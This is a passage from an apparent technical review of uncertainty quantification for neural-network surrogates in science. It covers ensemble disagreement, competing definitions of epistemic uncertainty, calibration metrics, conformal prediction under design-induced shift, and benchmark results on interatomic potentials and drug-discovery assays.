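Young proves two further results about ensembles. In the first, disagreement vanishes even though the epistemic uncertainty doesn't. The networks learn from many simulated problems, as prior-data fitted networks do, and three conditions hold:

- There is one best prediction for each dataset.
- The networks can represent it.
- Training reaches it.

In the coating example, the best prediction for the hot test is 50%, because the available data can't show the weakness. The networks all learn to make this same prediction.

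Young tested this on the version with 10% noise, using ensembles of eight small networks. Early in training, the networks' disagreement gave an epistemic uncertainty estimate of 0.231 nats. After 3,000 times as much training, the estimate had fallen to 0.00035 nats, although the true value stayed at 0.368. To represent the ignorance correctly, half the networks would have had to predict 10% and the other half 90%, but successful training removes this disagreement. This result applies to copies of a prior-data fitted network, as the previous section explained, but a deep ensemble trained on a single laboratory dataset doesn't meet its conditions.

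The second result is closer to such an ensemble. It concerns linear regression with more weights than measurements and no noise, so that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Each member starts from random weights with variance α² and follows the gradient until it fits. Training changes the weights only in directions that occur in the training inputs. In all other directions, the random starting values remain. The ensemble's variance for a new input x is therefore

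α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the training inputs. If the true weights come from a bell curve with variance τ², the correct Bayesian variance is

τ² ‖Px‖²

The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value, where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ is the standard deviation they should have. If α is a tenth of τ, the epistemic variance is a hundred times too small. In a test with 60 weights, 20 measurements and 256 networks, this formula matched the ensemble's variance with a median error of 1.9%, and the variance was correct only when α equalled τ.

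But the two formulas differ only by a constant, so the ensemble ranks the candidates correctly by epistemic uncertainty, whatever the value of α. In this idealised case, a scientist could correct the whole estimate by adjusting one number. The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary networks, which learn their own features and often stop training early. Huang and colleagues do find a related effect in very wide networks, whose training is nearly linear. The random function computed by the untrained network still affects the prediction after training.

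### What people mean by epistemic uncertainty

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes three conflicting ideas of epistemic uncertainty: how much plausible models disagree, how large the set of models that remain possible is, and how well the training data support a prediction.

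For example, suppose one chemist knows that a reaction either always works or never works, and considers both equally likely. Another considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement, the first chemist has more, because the variance of the success rate is 0.25 for the first and 0.083 for the second. If it means the number of possibilities left, the first chemist has much less, because there are only two. Neither definition measures how much data each belief is based on. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a related post by the same authors, concludes that uncertainties form a spectrum and don't divide cleanly into two kinds.

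Some researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about the weights, which can persist even when the prediction is certain. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer that have more units than they need. Suppose one unit multiplies a positive input by 2 and its output by 3, so it contributes 6x. Two units can produce the same total by contributing 1.5x and 4.5x, or 3x each, or any other split. If each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights in the original ratio of 2 to 3, every split fits the data equally well and has the same penalty on the weights, so the weights remain uncertain even with unlimited data.

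Rügamer confirmed this with simulated datasets of up to 16,384 examples. As the data grew, the predictions converged to the true function, but the spread of the weights didn't shrink. The remaining spread is harmless for error bars, since every split gives the same prediction. But it means a scientist should judge ignorance by the spread of the predictions, not of the weights.

The split between noise and ignorance also depends on the choice of model, just as it depended on whether humidity was recorded in the first section. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the decomposition a modelling convention. A wave in the data counts as noise under a straight-line model, but a more flexible model can learn it. If a laboratory changes its surrogate model during a project, the new noise estimates may not mean the same thing as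 the old ones.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would rather drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Researchers use "aleatoric" for the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the average noise in a model's predictions and the uncertainty left after unlimited data, all of which can differ. The paper instead defines uncertainty as the loss a person should expect from the best decision available with current knowledge. If the loss is squared error, this is the variance. How much of it is reducible depends on the loss, the learning method and the plan for collecting data.

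Material B from the first section had a total variance of 4.03, of which 2.67 was epistemic. One measurement of B lowers the variance of the next reading from 4.03 to 2.26. The reducible part is therefore 1.77 for a laboratory that can afford only that measurement, and the full 2.67 is relevant only with an unlimited budget. This approach is consistent with Young's view that reducibility depends on which data are available, and it also accounts for the budget. However, it requires predicting how the model will respond to data nobody has collected, and that prediction can be wrong.

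### Whether a useful ranking is enough

Researchers often reply to all these objections that a laboratory doesn't need a correct decomposition if the numbers help it choose good experiments. Bickford Smith and colleagues provide some evidence for this in their study of BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), a popular score that estimates how much one new outcome would reveal about a model's parameters. Many researchers treat this score as the model's epistemic uncertainty.

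In simple problems with exact Bayesian inference, BALD was often a poor estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce predictive uncertainty. In larger experiments, the model's total uncertainty was a better estimate of this reduction. Yet choosing data by BALD produced more accurate models than choosing by total uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that BALD works because it is better at estimating what the next measurement will reveal, which matters more when a laboratory chooses one experiment at a time. They don't claim that this holds in general.

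Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a way to test epistemic estimates directly when the outcome is yes or no. The test groups cases that receive the same set of probabilities from the members of an ensemble. The ensemble is "epistemically calibrated" if, within each group, the average squared gap between those probabilities and the observed frequency of "yes" equals the variance of the probabilities. Hoarau presents this as a partial answer to Jiménez and colleagues. Bias may make it impossible to know the full epistemic uncertainty, but a scientist can still check whether the estimates are trustworthy for particular groups of cases.

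The test is weaker than it sounds. If r is the observed frequency and p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities p, then

average of (r − p)² = (r − p̄)² + variance of p

The two sides of Hoarau's condition are equal whenever r = p̄, whatever the variance. If the outcome is "yes" half the time, members that predict 40%, 50% and 60% pass the test, and so do members that predict 10%, 50% and 90%. The test detects average predictions that are wrong for a particular pattern of disagreement, which ordinary calibration can miss, but it can't detect whether the disagreement itself is too large or too small. Dropout did well on this test in Hoarau's image classification experiments, but that is little evidence that its epistemic estimates are the right size.

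Bias is also a problem for the ranking argument, as two more candidates show.

| | Candidate C | Candidate D |
|---|---|---|
| True noise variance | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Error shared by every network | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted noise variance | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Predicted epistemic variance | about 0 | about 0 |

C lies in a region where every network makes the same mistake, while D is only noisy. Measuring C would reveal an error of 0.5, and measuring D would reveal almost nothing. But the networks' uncertainty estimates are identical for the two candidates, so no ranking based on those estimates can favour C. The ranking argument works when the networks disagree in the right places, even if by the wrong amount, as in the linear example, but it fails when they share the same error.

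A laboratory can find such regions by combining two checks that don't depend on the split. Replicates near C would give a noise variance of about 0.01. Comparing predictions with measurements held back from training would give an average squared error of about 0.26. The difference, 0.25, is the squared error of the predicted mean, which better modelling or more data could reduce. Both checks need measurements near the candidates, so they can't detect a shared mistake in a region the laboratory has never sampled.

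## Making intervals cover the truth as often as they claim

A laboratory that can't separate noise from ignorance can still use measurements held out of training to check whether its error bars are the right size overall. If about 90% of these measurements fall inside the network's 90% intervals, the intervals are calibrated at that level. If far fewer do, the network is overconfident. Correcting the intervals is usually easy, but the standard guarantees assume that new candidates resemble the old ones, and an optimiser searches for candidates that are different.

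### Scores for a predicted distribution

Let F(z) be the probability that the network assigns to a reading of at most z. For any level p, let p̂ be the share of held-out readings y with F(y) ≤ p. If the predictions are calibrated, p̂ equals p at every level, so one reading in ten falls below the predicted 10% quantile, half fall below the median, and so on. A plot of p̂ against p is the coverage curve. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, reduce it to one number by summing over a set of levels:

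calibration error = Σ (p − p̂)²

Coverage measured on a small test set is unreliable. With 50 held-out readings, the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated 90% interval has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Two other scores judge the whole distribution at once. The log score is the negative log-likelihood from the earlier sections, −log p(y), computed on held-out readings. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

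∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the reading is at most z and 0 otherwise. It has the same units as the reading, and for a prediction that is a single number it equals the absolute error. Both scores are proper, meaning that the true distribution gives the lowest average score. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret*, note that proper scores combine calibration with sharpness. The log score punishes overconfidence much more harshly. If a network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 and misses by 1, its log score is 48.6 and its CRPS is 0.94, so a few such misses can dominate an average log score.

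### One error bar for every compound

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose a network correctly predicts the mean melting point of every compound, and the readings have a standard deviation of 1 °C for half the compounds and 3 °C for the other half. One forecast gives each compound its own error bar, while another gives every compound the same distribution of errors, pooled from both groups. Both forecasts are calibrated across the full set of compounds, but only the first shows which compounds have noisier readings.

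| | Own error bar | Same error bar for all |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals, all compounds | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage, steady compounds | 90% | 99.99% |
| Coverage, noisy compounds | 90% | 80% |
| Average interval width | 6.6 °C | 7.7 °C |
| Average variance | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Average log score | 1.97 | 2.15 |
| Average CRPS | 1.13 | 1.19 |

The second forecast is calibrated at every level, but its error bars are useless for choosing between compounds. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore also require sharpness, which they measure by the average predicted variance. That measure can't distinguish the two forecasts in this example, because the average of 1 and 9 equals the variance of the pooled errors. The interval width and both proper scores do distinguish them.

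A finer check sorts the predictions into M bins by their predicted variance and compares predicted with actual errors in each. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is

ENCE = (1/M) Σ |√MV − √MSE| / √MV

where MV is a bin's average predicted variance and MSE is its average squared error. This exposes a network whose narrow error bars are too narrow and whose wide ones are too wide. But the shared error bar passes this check too, since every bin has a predicted variance of 5 and an average squared error of about 5. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) adds that outliers distort the ENCE and that, for a well-calibrated model, it grows with the square root of the number of bins.

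A ranking test measures whether larger error bars go with larger errors, for instance with a rank correlation. The shared error bar fails this test because it gives no ranking. Even perfect error bars don't get a perfect score, because a noisy compound has a larger error than a steady one only about 80% of the time. The test also uses only the order of the error bars, so making them all ten times too small wouldn't change the result.

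These measures can contradict each other. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets and found that they often disagreed about the same recalibrated model. They warn that researchers could pick whichever metric makes their method look best. They favour the ENCE and a score that combines coverage with width, while an earlier, smaller comparison favoured the calibration error of Kuleshov and colleagues. It seems safest to report coverage, width and a proper score together, and to choose them before seeing the results.

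### Stretching or relabelling the error bars

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one constant s. For a Gaussian, the value that minimises the log score on the held-out readings is given by

s² = average of (y − μ)² / σ²

If the typical miss is twice the predicted standard deviation, then s = 2 and every error bar doubles in width. The predicted means and the ranking of the error bars by size stay the same. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) reports that this scaling works about as well as more complicated corrections, with less risk of overfitting the held-out data.

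Scaling can't repair a wrong shape, such as a symmetric error bar on skewed readings. Kuleshov and colleagues correct the probabilities instead:

1. Compute F(y) for every held-out reading.
2. Take each of these values as a level p and find p̂, the share of readings with F(y) ≤ p.
3. Fit a curve R to the pairs (p, p̂), requiring only that it never falls (isotonic regression).
4. For a new candidate, replace F(z) with R(F(z)).

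If only 80 of 100 readings fall below the predicted 95% quantile, step 4 relabels that point as the 80% quantile, and the new 95% quantile lies further out. This relabeling lowered the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian network on all eight standard datasets tested, for example from 0.183 to 0.024 on stock data. With Bayesian linear regression, the error fell on six datasets and rose slightly on two.

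Both corrections need data that the network hasn't trained on, which is a problem for a laboratory with thirty measurements. Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*, refit the model once for each measurement, leaving that measurement out and predicting it. They then fit the correction to all these predictions together. (Whether this helps an optimiser is the subject of a later section.)

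### An interval from 99 residuals

Conformal prediction goes further and guarantees coverage for any sample size. It doesn't require the network to be accurate or the noise to be Gaussian. The split version, for a 90% interval, works like this:

1. Train the network on part of the data and hold back 99 measurements.
2. Compute the absolute residual |y − μ| for each of the 99.
3. Sort the residuals and call the 90th smallest q.
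4. For a new compound, give the interval from μ − q to μ + q.

If the new compound comes from the same source as the 99, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than q. For n held-out measurements and coverage 1 − α, q is the residual in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the held-out residuals are ranked from smallest to largest. If that place is beyond n, the interval is infinite. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 held-out measurements, and a finite 95% interval needs at least 19.

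This guarantee assumes that the held-out and new compounds are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the intervals are then wide because the residuals are large.

The 90% is an average over possible held-out sets and over inputs. The true coverage varies from one set of 99 residuals to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 points around 90%. Coverage can vary much more between inputs, because this basic version gives every compound an interval of the same width, like the shared error bar in the melting-point example. No method can fully fix this without further assumptions. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that any procedure that guarantees coverage at every input, for every possible data source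 and from a finite sample, must return infinite intervals.

The score |y − μ| / σ works better than the plain residual. If the laboratory ranks these scores, the interval becomes μ ± qσ, which is wider where the network predicts a larger error. This is equivalent to scaling the standard deviation, but with a coverage guarantee.

### Conformalised quantile regression

The same idea works for networks that predict quantiles. Romano and colleagues introduced conformalised quantile regression in 2019. A network first learns the 5% and 95% quantiles with the pinball loss, and the score for each held-out reading is how far it lies outside them:

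score = max(lower quantile − y, y − upper quantile)

Suppose the network predicts a yield between 70% and 88%. A reading of 91% scores 3 because it lies 3 points above the interval, and a reading of 80% scores −8 because it lies 8 points inside the nearer edge. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 2, the laboratory widens every interval by 2 points at each end, so 70% to 88% becomes 68% to 90%. If that score were negative, the intervals would narrow. The corrected intervals stay asymmetric and are still wider where the network predicts more noise, but they all change by the same amount, however badly the network did in any one region.

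When outcomes form separate clusters, Park and colleagues score a reading by how much of the predicted probability lies where the density is at least as high as it is at that reading. The resulting region can have several pieces. On simulated problems with two clusters, these regions were shorter in total than the intervals from conformalised quantile regression, which have to include the gap between the clusters.

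### When the network chooses the compounds

The rank argument fails once researchers use the network's predictions to choose the next compound. They favour compounds with high predictions, and some predictions are high only because they are wrong, so the new residual is no longer equally likely to take any rank. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. The relation between a compound and its readings stays the same, but the distribution of new compounds depends on the training data.

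Their remedy weights each residual by the probability of its input under the design procedure divided by that input's probability in the original data. Suppose 90% of the laboratory's compounds are of a familiar type and 10% are unusual, and the design procedure proposes each type half the time. The weights are then 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for familiar compounds and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for unusual ones. Among 99 held-out residuals, the 90 from familiar compounds have a total weight of 50 and the 9 from unusual compounds have a total weight of 45. A new unusual candidate adds 5, bringing the total to 100, and the method treats the candidate's unknown residual as infinite.

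If the unusual compounds have the nine largest residuals, the familiar ones contribute the first 50 units of weight, and eight unusual ones bring the total to 90. The interval therefore extends to the 98th smallest residual instead of the 90th. A candidate from an even rarer type, with a weight above about 10.6, would have more than a tenth of the total weight, so its interval would be infinite.

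The example uses fixed weights, which is correct if the 99 measurements weren't used to train the network or design the candidates. When there are too few measurements to hold any back, Fannjiang and colleagues use all of them for both training and calibration. For each possible outcome for the new candidate, they add that outcome to the data, retrain with one measurement left out at a time, and work out which compounds each retrained model would have proposed. With 96 measurements and 111 possible outcomes, this takes 10,767 training runs. Linear models and Gaussian processes have a shortcut that needs only 97, but neural networks generally don't.

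### Coverage for designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues first tested the full method on fluorescent proteins, using a dataset with the measured brightness of all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations. They fitted a linear model to 96, 192 or 384 of these measurements, then sampled designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). A larger λ makes the search greedier. In each setting, the 90% intervals for blue fluorescence covered the true value in about 90% to 92.4% of 2,000 runs. But in the greediest search, with 96 or 192 measurements, many intervals were uninformative because they included every brightness in the dataset.

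In the second test, a neural network learned from about 7.5 million sequences to predict how well variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy package their genetic cargo. The residuals came from 10,000 other sequences. Coverage stayed close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. The average interval width barely increased as λ rose to 4, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals.

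Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, repeated the virus test with three methods that predict whole distributions. All three covered too few outcomes until weights were added, which returned coverage to about 90% or slightly more. The weights in this test came from known sequence distributions, but laboratories often have to estimate them. In a simulation with shifted inputs, unweighted coverage was 83% to 88%, and estimated weights raised it to 91% to 94%. Allowing for errors in the weights raised it to 95% to 97%, but also widened the intervals.

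Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is only about 36 for the 99 residuals in the example above. *KMM-CP* (2026) identifies effective sample size as one factor that determines coverage under shift. On benchmarks of molecular properties, its method achieved more reliable coverage than standard weighting, partly by giving no intervals for molecules too unlike the measured ones.

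### Many rounds of experiments

Fannjiang and colleagues suggest comparing the intervals at different values of λ and picking a search that is ambitious but not too uncertain. However, *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee applies only to a design procedure chosen in advance. Using the intervals to choose the procedure makes it depend on the data in a way the weights don't account for, so the guarantee no longer holds.

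The alternative method starts from a procedure already known to be safe, such as proposing variants like those that worked before. It limits how many times more likely the new procedure can be to propose any candidate than the safe one, and it raises this limit until the weighted estimate of risk reaches the laboratory's tolerance. The guarantee then holds over several rounds for the procedure actually used, apart from a term for how much the limit would change if one measurement were different. In a simulated sequence-design problem, more than 80% of the unrestricted proposals soon violated the constraints, while the method kept violations under control. The experiments controlled the rate of violations, not the coverage of intervals, and they used approximate weights because exact ones take too long to compute. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) also stresses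 that weighting each measurement separately doesn't account for the dependence between rounds.

Deshpande and colleagues update the relabelling curve after every reading instead of using weights. Their method guarantees calibration in the long run for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. On data about toxicity to fathead minnows, it lowered the calibration error from 0.0111 to 0.0031. But the error bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings, which is slow for a laboratory limited to fifty experiments. The guarantee also holds only on average over the whole sequence, so intervals that are too wide for ordinary candidates can offset ones that are too narrow for the best candidates.

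### Separate corrections for noise and ignorance

All the corrections above work on the total uncertainty. The noisy material A and the unfamiliar material B from the first section have the same predicted mean and total variance, so scaling, relabelling and conformal prediction would give them identical intervals. Even perfectly calibrated intervals wouldn't show which of the two to measure.

Some conformal methods include estimates of epistemic uncertainty in the score. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, 2025) does this so that intervals widen where data are sparse. In a simulated example, standard scores did this less well. *CREDO* (2026) also divides each interval's width into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

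Azizi and colleagues calibrate the two parts with separate constants. Their interval extends on each side of the prediction by

γ₁ × aleatoric width + γ₂ × epistemic width

One way to set γ₁ and γ₂ is to try many values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁, choose γ₁ for each ratio by the conformal rule, and keep the ratio with the lowest pinball loss.

Scaling the aleatoric and epistemic widths by separate constants, γ₁ and γ₂, can correct errors that scaling the total width by one constant can't. Suppose the aleatoric width is 2 everywhere, and the epistemic width is 0.1 near the data and 1 far away. The total widths are then 2.1 and 3. If the correct widths are 1.4 and 5, no single constant gives both, but γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 4 do.

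On 17 real datasets, the intervals were on average 17.5% and 28.3% narrower than those of two baselines that each calibrated only one kind of uncertainty, while still reaching the target coverage. The main experiments used models such as decision trees, but deep ensembles gave similar improvements. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to classification, using one constant to adjust the confidence of each network in an ensemble and another to adjust how much the networks' predictions differ. On text classification, this reduced the log score by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods, and five networks calibrated this way could do better than fifty calibrated with a single constant.

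Better intervals are only indirect evidence that the two parts are correctly labelled. The method can separate them only if they vary differently across the held-out inputs. If the epistemic width is always a fixed fraction of the aleatoric width, many pairs of constants give the same intervals. Rescaling also cannot reveal a mistake that every network shares. Candidate C in the previous section had a predicted epistemic width of about zero because the networks shared such a mistake, and multiplying that width by any reasonable γ₂ keeps it near zero.

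## Results on molecules, materials and proteins

Many of the tests so far used simulated data, where researchers know the true curve and noise. With real molecules, materials and proteins, they usually train each method on part of a dataset and compare its error bars with its errors on the rest. No method has done best in all of these comparisons. Ensembles often give the most accurate predictions, but how good their error bars look depends on how researchers choose the test data and which part of the uncertainty they score.

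A random split puts close relatives of the training compounds in the test set, but a laboratory looking for something new needs predictions for compounds unlike those it has measured. Some studies therefore use a shifted split, which holds back whole chemical families, later experiments or heavily mutated proteins for testing.

### Interatomic potentials

Quantum-mechanical calculations give the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, but they are slow. An interatomic potential is a faster substitute, now often a neural network trained on thousands of these calculations. Simulations use it to move atoms in many tiny steps, and a wrong force can push the atoms into a structure that couldn't exist.

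*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) compared ensembles with three methods that take less compute because they need only one network: a variance output, evidential regression and Gaussian mixtures. No method did best on every metric, and the single-network methods couldn't consistently match the ensembles.

A newer comparison shows where single networks succeed and where they fail. Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, tested an ensemble of ten plain networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a network with a variance output, a mixture density network and a variational Bayesian network. They tuned each method separately for each element, training 16,250 networks in all. Their calibration error compares each predicted standard deviation σ with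 the size of the actual miss:

calibration error = √(average of (σ − |y − μ|)²)

The first dataset covered six elements, with at least 150 structures each and a random tenth held back for testing. The method with the lowest calibration error for forces varied by element. It was the mixture network for copper and molybdenum, the variance output for lithium and silicon, the Bayesian network for germanium and the ensemble for nickel. Dropout did worst on average. The ensemble's error bars were consistently too narrow, while those of the networks with a variance output were slightly too wide on average.

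That slight excess may not be a fault. If errors are Gaussian, the average absolute error is only about 0.8σ, so even perfect error bars look too wide by 0.2σ on this measure. The calibration error is lowest when error bars are about 20% too narrow, so the ensemble looks better calibrated than it is.

A predicted noise variance works here even though repeating a quantum-mechanical calculation gives almost exactly the same answer. As an earlier section showed, the predicted noise also includes errors in the mean. With almost no noise in the data, the "noise" output must mostly reflect the network's own error, and it is useful if there are enough nearby examples to learn that error from.

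The second dataset contained 6,066 carbon structures of 17 types. Most were amorphous solids, and some types, such as liquid carbon, had very few examples. For forces, the ensemble had the lowest calibration error on every type except the two most common. On the full dataset, the single networks' calibration error was three to five times as large as the ensemble's.

Wimer and colleagues found that the mixture network's errors were fairly small on most of the rarer types, but its predicted standard deviation hardly changed from one type to the next, so the error bars for those types were much too wide. A scientist who trusted them might run new calculations on structures the network already predicts well. Still, a single network takes about a tenth of the ensemble's computing time, so it is a reasonable choice when the training data cover every type of structure evenly.

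### Bayesian networks and deep ensembles

*Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compared an ensemble of five networks with two variational Bayesian networks. One used the mean-field approximation, and the other, called radial, let the weights vary together. The main dataset was 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide. The researchers trained on either the full training set or a fifth of the data, and tested on the same 781 structures both times. They also used QM7, a set of 7,165 small organic molecules.

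The table gives the average error in energy (in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom), the log score, the gap between the coverage curve and perfect calibration, and the rank correlation between error bars and errors. Lower values are better for every measure except the rank correlation.

| Data and method | Average error | Log score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
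| Titanium dioxide, full: ensemble | 6 | −4.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Titanium dioxide, full: mean-field | 21 | −2.9 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Titanium dioxide, full: radial | 21 | −2.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Titanium dioxide, one fifth: ensemble | 35 | −3.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Titanium dioxide, one fifth: mean-field | 54 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Titanium dioxide, one fifth: radial | 77 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| QM7: ensemble | 7.1 | −4.3 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
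| QM7: mean-field | 7.7 | −1.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| QM7: radial | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

With a fifth of the data, the radial network had the best calibration error in the table and by far the worst log score. Its root-mean-square error was 466, six times its average error, so a few misses must have been very large. Its average predicted standard deviation was only 45. A miss of 466 with a predicted standard deviation of 45 adds about 54 to the log score, which accounts for most of the network's score of 58. A miss of that size barely changes the coverage curve, because every reading outside the interval counts the same.

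The ensemble also made some very large errors, with a root-mean-square error of 291 and an average standard deviation of 46. If it had given every structure an error bar of 46, its log score would have been about 18. Its actual score was −3.3, so it must have predicted much wider error bars for the structures it got badly wrong. Wider error bars on those structures are more useful to a laboratory than a slightly better coverage curve.

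On QM7, both Bayesian networks had a slightly lower root-mean-square error than the ensemble (13.3 and 13.0, against 15.2). Training times on the full titanium dioxide data were similar, but the ensemble predicted about 20 times faster because each Bayesian prediction averaged over 20 sets of weights.

These results are stronger evidence against variational approximations than against Bayesian inference itself. Farris and colleagues didn't test Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, although the titanium dioxide networks had only 2,642 weights, probably few enough for it to be feasible.

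### Molecular properties and drug discovery

Drug researchers often measure the concentration at which a compound has half its maximum effect and report it on a logarithmic scale. A difference of 1 on this scale is a factor of ten in concentration, and 0.3 is a factor of two.

An early comparison, *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues, 2020), tested uncertainty estimates from ensembles of 16 networks, predicted variances, distances to the training molecules, and networks combined with other models such as Gaussian processes. No method was clearly best across the five datasets, and each method ranked errors poorly on at least some of them. The researchers found no property of a dataset that predicted these failures, so they could be found only by trial and error.

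In *Combining Bayesian and Evidential Uncertainty Quantification for Improved Bioactivity Modeling*, Khalil, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) ran the same methods on a familiar and a shifted split of the data. They grouped compounds by scaffold, the core of rings and linkers. In the familiar split, every group appeared in both the training and the test data in proportion to its size. In the shifted split, whole groups appeared only in the test data. The table shows their results for the concentration measurements described above. The miscalibration area is the area between the coverage curve and perfect calibration, so lower is better.

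| Method | Root-mean-square error, familiar | Root-mean-square error, new scaffolds | Miscalibration, familiar | Miscalibration, new scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with a variance output | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| Ensemble of 100 such networks | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.129 | 0.031 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.026 | 0.085 |
| One evidential network | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
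| Ensemble of 10 evidential networks | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Evidential network with dropout | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.125 | 0.042 |

Every method made larger errors on new scaffolds than on the familiar split, as expected. But calibration improved for every method except dropout, which went from best to worst. A laboratory that chose dropout for its calibration on the familiar split would therefore have had the worst-calibrated method on new scaffolds.

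The predicted widths explain the reversal. On the familiar split, the ensemble's typical predicted standard deviation was 0.47, far below its error of 0.73. When it was trained and tested on the shifted split, its predicted standard deviation was 0.80 and its error was 0.88. Dropout's predicted standard deviation rose only from 0.67 to 0.74, while its error rose from 0.76 to 0.93. The ensemble's error bars may have widened because the compounds used to choose the training settings also had new scaffolds, which would favour networks that memorise less.

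These calibration figures use only the predicted noise, not the disagreement between networks. Another test, which includes both, discards the most uncertain predictions step by step and measures the error of the rest. Lower scores are better, and discarding at random scores about 0.95. On a second type of measurement, of how tightly compounds bind to proteins, the ensemble of 100 scored 0.61 on the familiar split and 0.84 on new scaffolds, losing about two thirds of its advantage over random discarding. On the concentration data, its score hardly changed (0.83 and 0.84).

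The single network with a variance output scored between 0.98 and 1.01 in all four tests, slightly worse than discarding at random. Predicted noise therefore did not help identify bad predictions here, though it had worked well for potentials with plenty of data.

The ensemble of ten evidential networks had the lowest error and the best CRPS in all four tests. It took about 9 hours of GPU time to train, compared with 111 hours for the ensemble of 100. Khalil and colleagues didn't include an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the evidential loss. The result also doesn't resolve the earlier objection to how this loss splits the uncertainty.

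### Testing on later experiments

Splitting data by scaffold can make the task harder than it is in practice, while splitting at random usually makes it too easy. In *Enhancing uncertainty quantification in drug discovery with censored regression labels*, Svensson, Friesacher and colleagues (2025) split the data by date instead, so the networks had to predict later experiments from earlier ones. They used 15 internal assays (standardised laboratory tests) from the drug company AstraZeneca, with about 5,000 to 92,000 compounds each. For each assay, they trained on the first one, two and three fifths of the data, which gives 45 cases.

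Up to 63% of the results in an assay were limits, such as "weaker than the lowest measurable value". The researchers changed the loss functions of most methods so that these limits could be used in training.

An ensemble of 50 plain networks was the most accurate method or tied for most accurate in 28 of the 45 cases, and mean-field variational inference was in 19. On the log score of the epistemic variance alone, mean-field inference was best or tied in 35 cases, while the ensembles were often overconfident.

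Assay readings are noisy and quantum-mechanical calculations aren't, which could explain why these results seem to contradict those on titanium dioxide. A correct epistemic variance leaves out the noise, so it should look too small against noisy readings. If noise and ignorance contribute equally to the error, 90% intervals based on a perfect epistemic estimate would cover only about three quarters of the readings. Mean-field inference may have scored well because its epistemic variance was large enough to cover some of the noise. A fairer test would add the predicted noise to the disagreement between networks, but Svensson and colleagues scored the two parts separately.

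Evidential networks did poorly on most of the assays, and their epistemic error bars were far too wide. They were also less accurate than the best methods on the two assays without limits, so their inability to use limits wasn't the main reason they did poorly. These results are less encouraging than those from the antibiotic screen by Soleimany and colleagues.

The assays also differed in how much their compounds changed over time. Eight measure general properties, such as solubility and toxicity, for compounds from all of the company's projects. Their mix of compounds stayed about the same, and the method that was most accurate early on usually remained so. The other seven each serve one drug project, and their compounds changed as the chemists pursued new ideas. On three of these, which method was most accurate changed considerably over time. A laboratory searching for better compounds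 is in much the same position as these projects, so it should compare its surrogates again as the search continues.

### Proteins

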